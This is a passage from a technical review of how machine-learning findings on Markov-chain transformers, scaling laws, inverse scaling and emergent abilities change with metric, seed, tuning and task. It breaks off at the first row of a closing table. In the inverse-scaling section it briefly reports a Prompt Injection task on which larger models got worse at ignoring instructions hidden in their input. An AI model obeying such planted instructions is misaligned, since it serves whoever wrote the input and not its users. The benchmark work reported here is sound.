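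The failure may not be permanent. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov data*, found that fixed-depth transformers reach a low loss on higher-order chains if trained long enough, and noted that this contradicts earlier findings. However, their experiments used randomly sampled chains, so both the task and the length of training changed.

### Finding a boundary

For the original one-layer network with tied weights and a small random start, the outcome on first-order chains depends mainly on whether p + q exceeds 1. The range of the parameters can therefore matter more than the number of tasks. If a researcher drew p and q uniformly between 0 and 1, half the chains would lie above the threshold, and two random chains would be on opposite sides half the time. If the researcher drew both values from below 0.5, every chain would lie below the threshold, and even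 a thousand of them would not reveal the reversal.

The experiments used chains with p + q equal to 0.5 and 1.3, which shows only that the threshold lies somewhere between those values. Theory puts it at exactly 1. The correlation between neighbouring symbols is 1 − p − q, so symbols tend to repeat when p + q is below 1 and to alternate when it is above 1. Anyone retesting a claim about these networks can therefore choose chains from both sides of the boundary. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) extends the theory to the course of training and identifies four stages in the loss curve of a simplified one-layer transformer on Markov chains. For most task families nobody has derived such a boundary, so researchers have to look for one by varying each parameter over a wide range.

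## Scaling laws: trends that change with the task and the setup

Nobody has derived a boundary like p + q = 1 for large language models. Developers instead train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to build. This method predicts the loss on ordinary text fairly well, but predicts performance on particular tasks much less reliably. Researchers disagree about how much of this unreliability comes from the tasks and how much from poorly tuned small models.

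### Fitting a law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They described the final loss with the formula

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

This adds a term for D, the number of training tokens, to the power law in the number of weights, N. L∞ is now the loss that remains however large N and D become. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is that from finite training. They estimated the five constants by minimising the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, with an error measure that gives outliers little weight.

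Models of the same size can finish training with different losses, depending on settings such as the learning rate. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) therefore keeps only the best run for each pair of model size N and amount of training data D before fitting the scaling law. The fitted law depends on how thorough the search for good settings was at each size.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) substitutes D = C/(6N) into the formula and sets the derivative with respect to N to zero, which gives

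best N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and best D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α equals β, both exponents are ½, so with ten times the compute, the model should be 3.2 times as large and trained on 3.2 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for N in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

Predicting the loss itself far beyond the data is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

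### From loss to task performance

Most users care about how well a model answers questions or writes code, which researchers call downstream performance. A downstream scaling law usually has two steps. The first predicts the loss from size, data or compute, and the second predicts the task score from the loss. A common form of the second step is

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

where y is the task score, x is the loss on a held-back collection of text (the validation corpus), and a, b and c are fitted constants. For example, with a = −0.05, b = 1 and c = 1, accuracy would rise from 39% at a loss of 2.5 to 63% at a loss of 2.0. Researchers call this law linear because y is a straight-line function of exp(c·x).

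Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the law fits. They took 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and sorted them by the shape of their curves. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 had one of five irregular patterns:

- inverse, where the score fell as the loss improved
- nonmonotonic, where it changed direction
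- noisy, where it improved but with a lot of scatter
- trendless
- breakthrough, where it stayed low and then rose quickly

The 39% applies to one formula and one set of models. The breakthrough tasks fit an S-shaped curve better than the linear law, so counting S-shaped curves as regular would raise the percentage, although such curves are hard to extrapolate from the flat part. The 46 tasks also came from well-known benchmarks rather than a random draw, and even a random sample of that size would give a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 54%. Still, a developer who has seen a clean curve on one task cannot assume that the next task will have one.

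### Changing the validation corpus

Gadre and colleagues pretrained models on several corpora, including C4 and RedPajama, two large collections of mainly web text. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted these models' task scores against their loss on C4, then against their loss on code in 100 programming languages.

| Task | Plotted against loss on C4 | Plotted against loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | The two pretraining corpora look equal | C4 looks better |
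| CoQA (answering questions in a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The order of the two corpora on CoQA reversed when the horizontal axis changed, although both plots showed the same models and CoQA scores. This is probably because RedPajama includes much source code, while C4's filters removed most of it. A RedPajama model therefore has a low loss on code relative to its general ability, so its CoQA score looks poor for that loss. The change of measure caused this reversal, not the task. Plotting the scores against compute instead would show which corpus gives better CoQA scores for the same compute.

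The effect fits a broader result. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used over 6,000 saved models to find out what determines the relation between validation loss and test loss, which they measured on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The relation followed a shifted power law,

test loss ≈ K·(validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on that corpus can reach on the two datasets. Changing the pretraining corpus moved the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, the optimiser settings or the length of text it could read hardly moved it, and changing the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) usually made only a small difference. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, had little effect.

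If two models have the same pretraining data and the same loss, they should have about the same abilities. This held across a wide range of setups, except possibly for some models from another group that lay off the curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that weight tying might be the reason, but they did not test this. Their smooth curves don't contradict the irregular ones from Lourie, Hu and Cho, who measured task scores instead of loss. For example, Mamba never beat chance on one set of science questions, but its loss on the correct answers still followed the power law.

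### Ten tasks in two studies

Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared trends on ten tasks that appear in both Gadre and colleagues' study and *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of models trained on different corpora. They measured every model's loss on C4 so that the horizontal axes matched. Three of the ten tasks had clearly different trends in the two studies, for different reasons.

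Scores on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, improved in both studies, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed. Under the retest labels, the trend held in direction.

CommonsenseQA had a nonmonotonic trend in Gadre and colleagues' results but a clean scaling law in the other study. It is hard to say what caused the reversal because the studies used different numbers of answer choices, which changes the task, and also differed in architecture and in how they worded and formatted the questions.

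On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gadre and colleagues' models improved but the DataDecide models had no visible trend. These results need not conflict, because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to emerge. The trend was clearer in Gadre and colleagues' models because they covered a wider range. A curve can be flat in one section and rise in another, so BoolQ should not count as a reversal. Before reporting that a trend has disappeared, a researcher needs to check that the retest covers the same range of losses as the original.

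These differences can be as mundane as a faulty answer key. The software Gadre and colleagues used had one for SIQA, a test of social reasoning and another of the ten tasks, so Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted the SIQA results but drew no conclusions from them.

### Inverse scaling

Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse as models grow. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe a public contest to find such tasks. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11, after checking the trends on several series of models that the entrants could not access.

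Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion weights and was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell throughout on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, a U-shaped trend, and improved throughout on one.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In one contest question, the model had to choose what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. A small model answers at random and scores about 50%. A medium-sized model can match "beagle" to "dog" but fails to account for the "not", so it scores below 50%. A large enough model handles the negation, and its score recovers. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it experimentally.

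McKenzie and colleagues point out that the recovery was incomplete on three of the six U-shaped tasks, where the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. They also found the opposite reversal on Prompt Injection, which tests whether a model ignores instructions hidden in its input. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ training operations and then declined, probably because the larger models had become better at following instructions, including the hidden ones.

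Later models do well on many of these tasks. McKenzie and colleagues report results for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on some of them. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested nine of the tasks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, models that can write out long reasoning before answering. A dash means neither source gives a later result.

| Task | What the model has to do | Trend with PaLM | Later results |
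|---|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | Apply "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | U-shaped | GPT-4 near perfect; all three 2025 models above 98% |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | U-shaped | GPT-4 at 100%; most 2025 models near perfect |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Improving | GPT-4 and most 2025 models near perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds information | Inverse | GPT-4 did well; longer reasoning made no difference in 2025 |
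| NeQA | Answer a negated question | U-shaped | Longer reasoning made no difference |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | U-shaped | All three improved with longer reasoning |
| Redefine | Use a new definition, such as π = 462 | Inverse | Claude improved with longer reasoning; the others were stable |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Inverse | GPT-4 mixed; Claude improved with longer reasoning |
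| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | U-shaped | GPT-4 below chance; o3 and o4-mini improved with reasoning, Claude got worse |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | U-shaped | – |
| Prompt Injection | Ignore instructions hidden in the input | Inverse | – |

The 2025 tests varied the length of the reasoning, not the size of the model, so they do not directly retest the original trend. Outsiders cannot retest it with these models either, because the developers have not published the models' sizes. But a model that scores above 98% on Modus Tollens clearly does not fail in the way that brought larger models close to 0% in the contest.

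Small changes to the task could also remove inverse scaling without a larger model. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example in the prompt, all four remaining inverse trends became U-shaped or flat. The contest tasks had won prizes for showing inverse scaling, so they were not a representative sample of tasks, but even among them the direction of the trend could change with one example.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* reports a similar dependence for longer reasoning. In one of its tasks, the model is told that you have a board game and a video game, given some irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many games you have. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 without reasoning, but after long reasoning it multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26. When the experimenters replaced the mathematical distractions with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, accuracy stayed nearly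 perfect, falling by at most about two percentage points. Whether longer reasoning harms simple counting therefore depends on what else the question contains.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared models that process both images and text, and found that smaller models still beat larger ones in a minority of comparisons, mostly in visual perception, spatial reasoning across several images and some science subjects. In some cases, the smaller model stayed ahead when both models reasoned step by step.

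*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems (7.7%) where models with up to 10 billion weights beat models with at least 70 billion. On those problems, the small models averaged 66.1% and the large ones 41.5%. The size of that gap means little by itself, because the researchers selected problems on which the small models did better. A fairer test would select the problems using some of the models and measure the gap using others.

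### Kaplan and Hoffmann

A conclusion can change even when the task stays nearly the same. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted power laws to language models and concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

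Both groups trained language models to predict the next token, but on different text and with different settings. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which did not lower the learning rate in time for shorter runs. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this on two corpora by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing one part of the setup after another. The table gives the exponent of C for the best model size.

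| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the cost of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Kaplan's original estimate was 0.88. Correcting for batch size (the number of tokens in each training step) lowered it to 0.73, which gives the 5.5-fold figure. Porian and colleagues reproduced both estimates.

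Each change mattered most for small models. The last layer, which turns the network's internal vector into predictions for the next token, accounts for about 10% of the compute in the larger models but up to 90% in the smallest. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, likewise focus on the embedding weights, which Kaplan left out of the parameter count and Hoffmann included. The warm-up, a period when the learning rate rises gradually from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens whatever the model's size. Small models needed extra data to get through it, so the best model size appeared too small when compute was low and appeared to rise too quickly as compute increased. The learning rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference, and the final setup matched their exponent with a constant learning rate.

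The exponents for the two corpora never differed by more than 0.03 at any step, while the changes of setup moved the exponent by about 0.34. Both corpora consist of English text from the web, so the agreement doesn't extend to every kind of data. Someone who knew only the two original papers could easily have attributed their disagreement to their different datasets.

### Tuning as a rival explanation

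In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that poor tuning explains why scaling laws often seem to fail in small models. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on models with up to 268 million. For each size, they tried different numbers of random combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size, and kept the best.

| Configurations per size | Result |
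|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | A visible law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need so many attempts because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four attempts would all fall outside that range 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% of the time for the larger one. With 64 attempts, this would happen less than 1% of the time even for the smaller model. Too little tuning therefore makes small models look worse than they are and exaggerates the benefit of size. Porian and colleagues saw the same pattern when their corrections lowered the loss a lot for small compute budgets and only slightly for large ones.

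Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried six definitions of the weight count and got a reasonable law from each, whereas counting the last layer lowered Porian and colleagues' exponent by more than 0.1. Both results can hold, because a curve can predict the loss well under several definitions and still imply different ways to divide the compute.

To show what careful small experiments can do, Lourie, Cho and colleagues revisited the question of where to put normalisation layers in a transformer. These layers keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range. The original 2017 design put them after the step that adds each block's output to its input (post-norm), and later designs put them before each block (pre-norm). An influential 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for machine translation with plenty of data. The field settled on pre-norm only after a theoretical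 analysis in 2020.

The study trained pre-norm and post-norm models at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million weights, with 128 configurations of pre-norm at each size and up to 512 of post-norm. The compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size, so all these runs together used less compute than five runs of a model with a billion weights. Pre-norm was easier to tune and had a lower loss for the compute it used over these sizes.

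Beyond those sizes, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better if each design could have its own L∞, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both shared the same L∞. Small models give very little information about L∞, so Lourie, Cho and colleagues advise against choosing a design by its extrapolated loss. They also kept the pretraining data fixed, so their experiment cannot show whether the 2019 exception for translation was a real difference between tasks or another effect of tuning.

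Better tuning probably wouldn't straighten all 28 irregular curves either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same data and loss have the same abilities. If so, poor tuning moves a model along the curve that links loss to task performance without changing the curve's shape. Tuning is therefore a strong explanation for disagreements about how loss depends on size, but a weaker one for task scores that fall as the loss improves.

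### Choosing training data with small models

Comparisons of training data are harder, because a new corpus can change what a given loss means for a model's abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues limit their method to changes of model for this reason. Tuning also affects these comparisons. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 125 million weights on a web corpus and on a version with more of its duplicates removed. The original corpus gave better results at one common learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the order.

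They explain the reversal with a single training step. If g is the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the validation data and H the curvature of the validation loss, a step with learning rate η changes the validation loss by about

−η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term is how much the step lowers the loss by moving in a useful direction, and the second is how much overshooting raises it. Suppose that g_val · g is 3 for corpus A and 2 for corpus B, and that gᵀHg is 100 for A and 20 for B. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.025 and B by 0.019. At η = 0.04, A lowers it by 0.040 and B by 0.064. The ranking of the two corpora changes at η = 0.025.

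At very low learning rates only the first term matters, so Wang and colleagues recommend using such rates to compare corpora. They tested this on 23 corpora, with larger models tuned separately for each one. Lowering the small model's learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ raised the rank correlation between the small and large models' results above 0.95, even though such a low rate gives a poor model.

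Magnusson and colleagues measured how often small experiments lead to the right choice of data. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three random seeds. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that did better with a small model also did better with a model of 1 billion weights. With small models of 150 million weights, this held for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several sizes did no better for the same compute.

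The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong. Not all of them were true reversals. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs at the largest size was as high as two percentage points, so some pairs were probably too close to separate. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves of two corpora cross, but found it difficult to distinguish real crossings from noise. They also set the learning rate by model size instead of tuning it for each corpus, a practice Wang and colleagues criticise, so better tuning might change some of the large models' rankings too.

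The 80% figure is for the average score on ten tasks, and predictability varied widely among them. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, results from small models predicted the better corpus with 100,000 times less compute than the final runs. HellaSwag needed far more compute, and on BoolQ only partly trained full-size models gave useful predictions. Using the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy made two programming tests about 80% predictable, but did not bring the same improvement on two mathematics tests.

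## Emergence: sudden or gradual, depending on metric, seed and task

Researchers dispute whether abilities emerge suddenly as models grow. An apparent jump may reflect a sudden change in the models, but it can also come from the metric, the random seed of a single training run or the choice of task.

### The original curves

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict emergent abilities, as they defined them. As evidence, they plotted scores on each task against training compute, with a separate model at each point. The scores stay near chance over a wide range of compute and then rise.

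GPT-3 models scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even GPT-3 with 175 billion weights failed to beat chance. Its developers suspected the architecture or training objective was the cause, but PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion weights without the changes they had suggested.

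Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears can change, for instance with better training data. This happened with MMLU. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights could outperform the largest GPT-3 after training on more and better-filtered text. MMLU therefore did not require a model with 70 billion weights.

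### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. If the answer has L tokens, the probability that all of them are right is

p^L

The table shows what happens as p rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.98.

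| Per-token accuracy | Exact match, 1 token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Average wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 1% | 4.0 |
| 0.85 | 85% | 44% | 4% | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 12% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 36% | 1.0 |
| 0.98 | 98% | 90% | 67% | 0.4 |

Answer length is a task parameter. For the same underlying improvement, a researcher testing one-token answers would report steady progress, while one testing 20-token answers would report an ability that was almost absent and then appeared.

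Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy seemed to jump when the answers had four or five digits. The jump disappeared when they scored the same outputs by edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens that need correcting.

Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model that gets each token right with probability p = 0.80 answers about 1.2% of 20-token questions correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it would score zero about 31% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance. Large gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. The four GPT-3 models available had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion weights, and even a gradual rise between the last two would look like a jump.

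They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used each metric. In a more direct test, they rescored LaMDA's answers to multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the apparent emergence disappeared.

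Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact match can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they also pointed out that scores jump on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute those jumps to the rule that a model gets credit only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. This rule can produce a sharp rise in the average score only if the correct option becomes the most probable on many questions at about the same model size, which itself needs an explanation.

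### A threshold that survived a change of metric

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They related scores on 12 benchmarks to pretraining loss rather than to model size. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On these, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whether they had 1.5, 6 or 32 billion weights.

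The multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain the plateau, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four benchmarks are harder, but they did not test this by varying difficulty.

For MMLU and C-Eval, they also measured the probability of the correct option, which began to rise at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but was no better than the 0.75 that a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%:

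(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model can improve its Brier score to 0.75, the score for uniform guessing, just by becoming less confident, without learning which answers are right. A smooth Brier curve is therefore good evidence of gradual learning only once the score falls below 0.75.

A loss threshold also explains why the necessary model size changes. If the threshold is η, setting the scaling law L(N, D) equal to η and solving for N gives

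N = [A / (η − L∞ − B/D^β)]^(1/α)

More training data, D, makes B/D^β smaller and therefore lowers the number of weights needed. Better data can also change the constants.

This evidence supports a threshold but not a sudden leap, since scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. That value applies only to this corpus and tokenizer. Du and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and data, and tried continuous metrics on only two of the four benchmarks.

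### One seed jumps and another rises steadily

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds of small transformers at each size for *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, now titled *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Their two synthetic tasks test length generalisation, the ability to solve longer problems than those in the training data.

| | Counting | Addition |
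|---|---|---|
| What the network does | Counts from one number to another, such as 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Adds two numbers, with the digits in reverse order and labelled by position |
| Longest training example | 30 | 35 |
| Test length | 60 | 40 |
| Seeds per size | 250 | 200 |
| Widths | 64 to 1,024, with 4 layers | 64 to 768, with 6 layers |
| Depths, at width 512 | 1 to 8 layers | 1 to 12 layers |

At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low accuracy, although only the seed differed. Zhao and colleagues drew a curve of accuracy against size for each seed and rated its shape with two scores:

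breakthroughness = R / √(median squared step)

linearity = R / √(mean squared step)

Here a step is the change in accuracy from one size to the next, and R is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, made negative if the highest comes at a smaller size than the lowest. If accuracy at five sizes is 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, breakthroughness and linearity are both 4. If it is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100%, breakthroughness is 100 and linearity is 2.1. On the counting task, seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness and seed 205 the highest linearity.

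Breakthroughness uses the same formula as the emergence score in Schaeffer and colleagues' study of BIG-Bench. It is very sensitive to small changes on the flat part of a curve. Replacing 1, 2 and 3% with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3% in the second example would raise breakthroughness from 100 to 1,000.

Networks of different sizes don't have related starting weights even when they share a seed number, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws. Suppose the chance of success at five sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. A study with one run per size would then show a single jump from failure to success 57% of the time, at any of the last four sizes. In another 41% of cases, a larger network would fail after a smaller one had succeeded, and the study might report inverse scaling.

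On the addition task, the most common accuracy across runs jumped at a particular network size, but the average accuracy and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. Highly successful runs did appear abruptly, when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs still failed at that size, so a study with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

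The effect of width depended on the task. Wider networks had higher average accuracy on addition, but on counting the average fell over part of the range before recovering. The counting networks that succeeded (those above 50% accuracy) kept improving with width, so the average fell because a smaller share of networks succeeded. The addition and counting experiments also used different depths and learning rates, which may partly explain the difference.

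The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the lowest probability a network gave to any correct token in the answer, so they did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. They were less distinct for counting.

### Seeds in language models

To test larger models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, randomised the final attention layer and output layer, and continued training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. MMLU results again formed clusters across seeds, and measuring loss instead of accuracy revealed clusters among the weak models. The distribution of training loss across seeds had only one smooth peak. This evidence is weaker than full pretraining runs would provide, because most of each model started from the same trained weights. Zhao and colleagues attribute emergence on MMLU to learning the answer format, a much narrower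 ability than knowing the subjects.

They trained other small language models from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler, wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb. The questions in the training data fit both rules. The test used sentences for which the two rules give different questions, with 80 seeds for each setting. Most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, whereas three-layer networks clustered around 70%.

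Averaging over seeds did not always produce a smooth curve. When the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule reached 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied full pretraining runs of Pythia, a public series of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. On a task where the model must repeat an earlier sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing differed widely between seeds, though larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten seeds learned it at both 160 and 410 million weights, but some of the smaller models never did.

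These jumps happen during training, whereas Wei and colleagues described jumps with model size. The first could produce the second. If training always stops at the same step, some seeds will have learned the task by then and others won't, and the share of seeds that have learned it will grow with model size.

Baherwani and colleagues also identified what changes inside the model by copying the attention patterns (how much the model uses each earlier token) of up to 16 attention heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The probability of the correct token also jumped in three other tasks: another kind of repetition, completing a pattern and identifying the indirect object of a sentence.

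### Longer inputs turn smooth curves into sudden ones

Baherwani and colleagues then built two task families in which they could adjust how hard the right attention pattern was to find. One, the linear map, combines several sparse parity problems, with each output bit the parity of s bits out of S. With S = 8, a transformer could learn the task for any s. With S = 16 it struggled when s was near 8, and with S = 32 it made little progress in 10,000 steps unless s was 1 or 32.

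The other family uses cellular automata, rows of cells where each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. On short rows the loss fell smoothly, but on longer rows it plateaued before dropping sharply. With 512 cells, no network made progress in 10,000 steps. The kind of rule stayed the same, but a researcher who tested only short rows would conclude that transformers learn such rules gradually. Because each batch had a fixed number of tokens, longer rows also meant fewer examples per batch. Even so, when the researchers biased attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length.

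Which architecture did better also depended on the task. MLP-Mixer, which combines positions using a fixed learned matrix instead of attention, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on cellular automata.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived the length of the plateau for a simpler task. The input has T tokens, each a list of d numbers, and only the last token matters. Attention starts out spread evenly, so the relevant token gets a weight of just 1/T and the output weights learn slowly. As they improve, attention gets a clearer training signal, which in turn helps the output weights. This feedback ends the plateau abruptly. In a simplified attention model, the time until the loss falls to a fraction 1 − ε of its starting value is about

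(T√d / 2) × ln(εT√d)

They also fitted power laws to the plateau length in simulations of this model and in a two-layer transformer. The table shows how much the plateau lengthens or shortens according to those fits.

| Change to the task | Simplified model | Two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Double the sequence length T | × 1.99 | × 1.74 |
| Double the dimension d | × 1.40 | × 2.45 |
| Show the relevant token twice | × 0.50 | × 0.57 |

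Each effect had the same direction in the simplified model and the transformer, but sequence length mattered more than dimension in the simplified model and less in the transformer. Zucchet and colleagues found that the optimiser, the architecture and details of the task all influence the exponents, so predicting timing in a new setting requires measuring them again.

How often a task appears in the training data can also determine the model size needed to learn it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, each made up of several features. They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength.

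Suppose there are two tasks, each with features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If the common task makes up 92% of the data, its features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06. The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.08, so a network needs a width of four to learn any of that task. If the rare task's share rises from 8% to 25%, a width of two is enough. The small networks in these experiments could represent each task but failed to learn the rare ones because the common tasks took up their capacity.

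Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added new tasks to the pretraining data of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) likewise reports a power law between model size and how often knowledge must appear in the training data before a model begins to acquire it.

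Researchers can also forecast when a capability will emerge in an individual run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 transformers with identical settings and predicted when each would learn induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. The predictions were based on when the model formed an attention head that looks at the previous token. This timing had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the timing of induction and gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

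*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) fitted a timing constant to five Pythia models and used it to predict the timing in six others, with a median error of 5%. The paper presents this as a counterexample to the random timing that Baherwani and colleagues reported. But both results can be true if the seed determines when the precursor forms and the ability then follows on a fairly regular schedule. The timing would then become predictable only partway through training, once the precursor had formed. Such forecasts need a known precursor, and Zucchet and colleagues note that researchers can usually identify measures of hidden progress only after an ability has emerged.

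### Which claims survive all three changes

| Claim | Different metric | Different seeds | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 models gain arithmetic suddenly with size | Reversed | Not tested in these studies | Depends on answer length |
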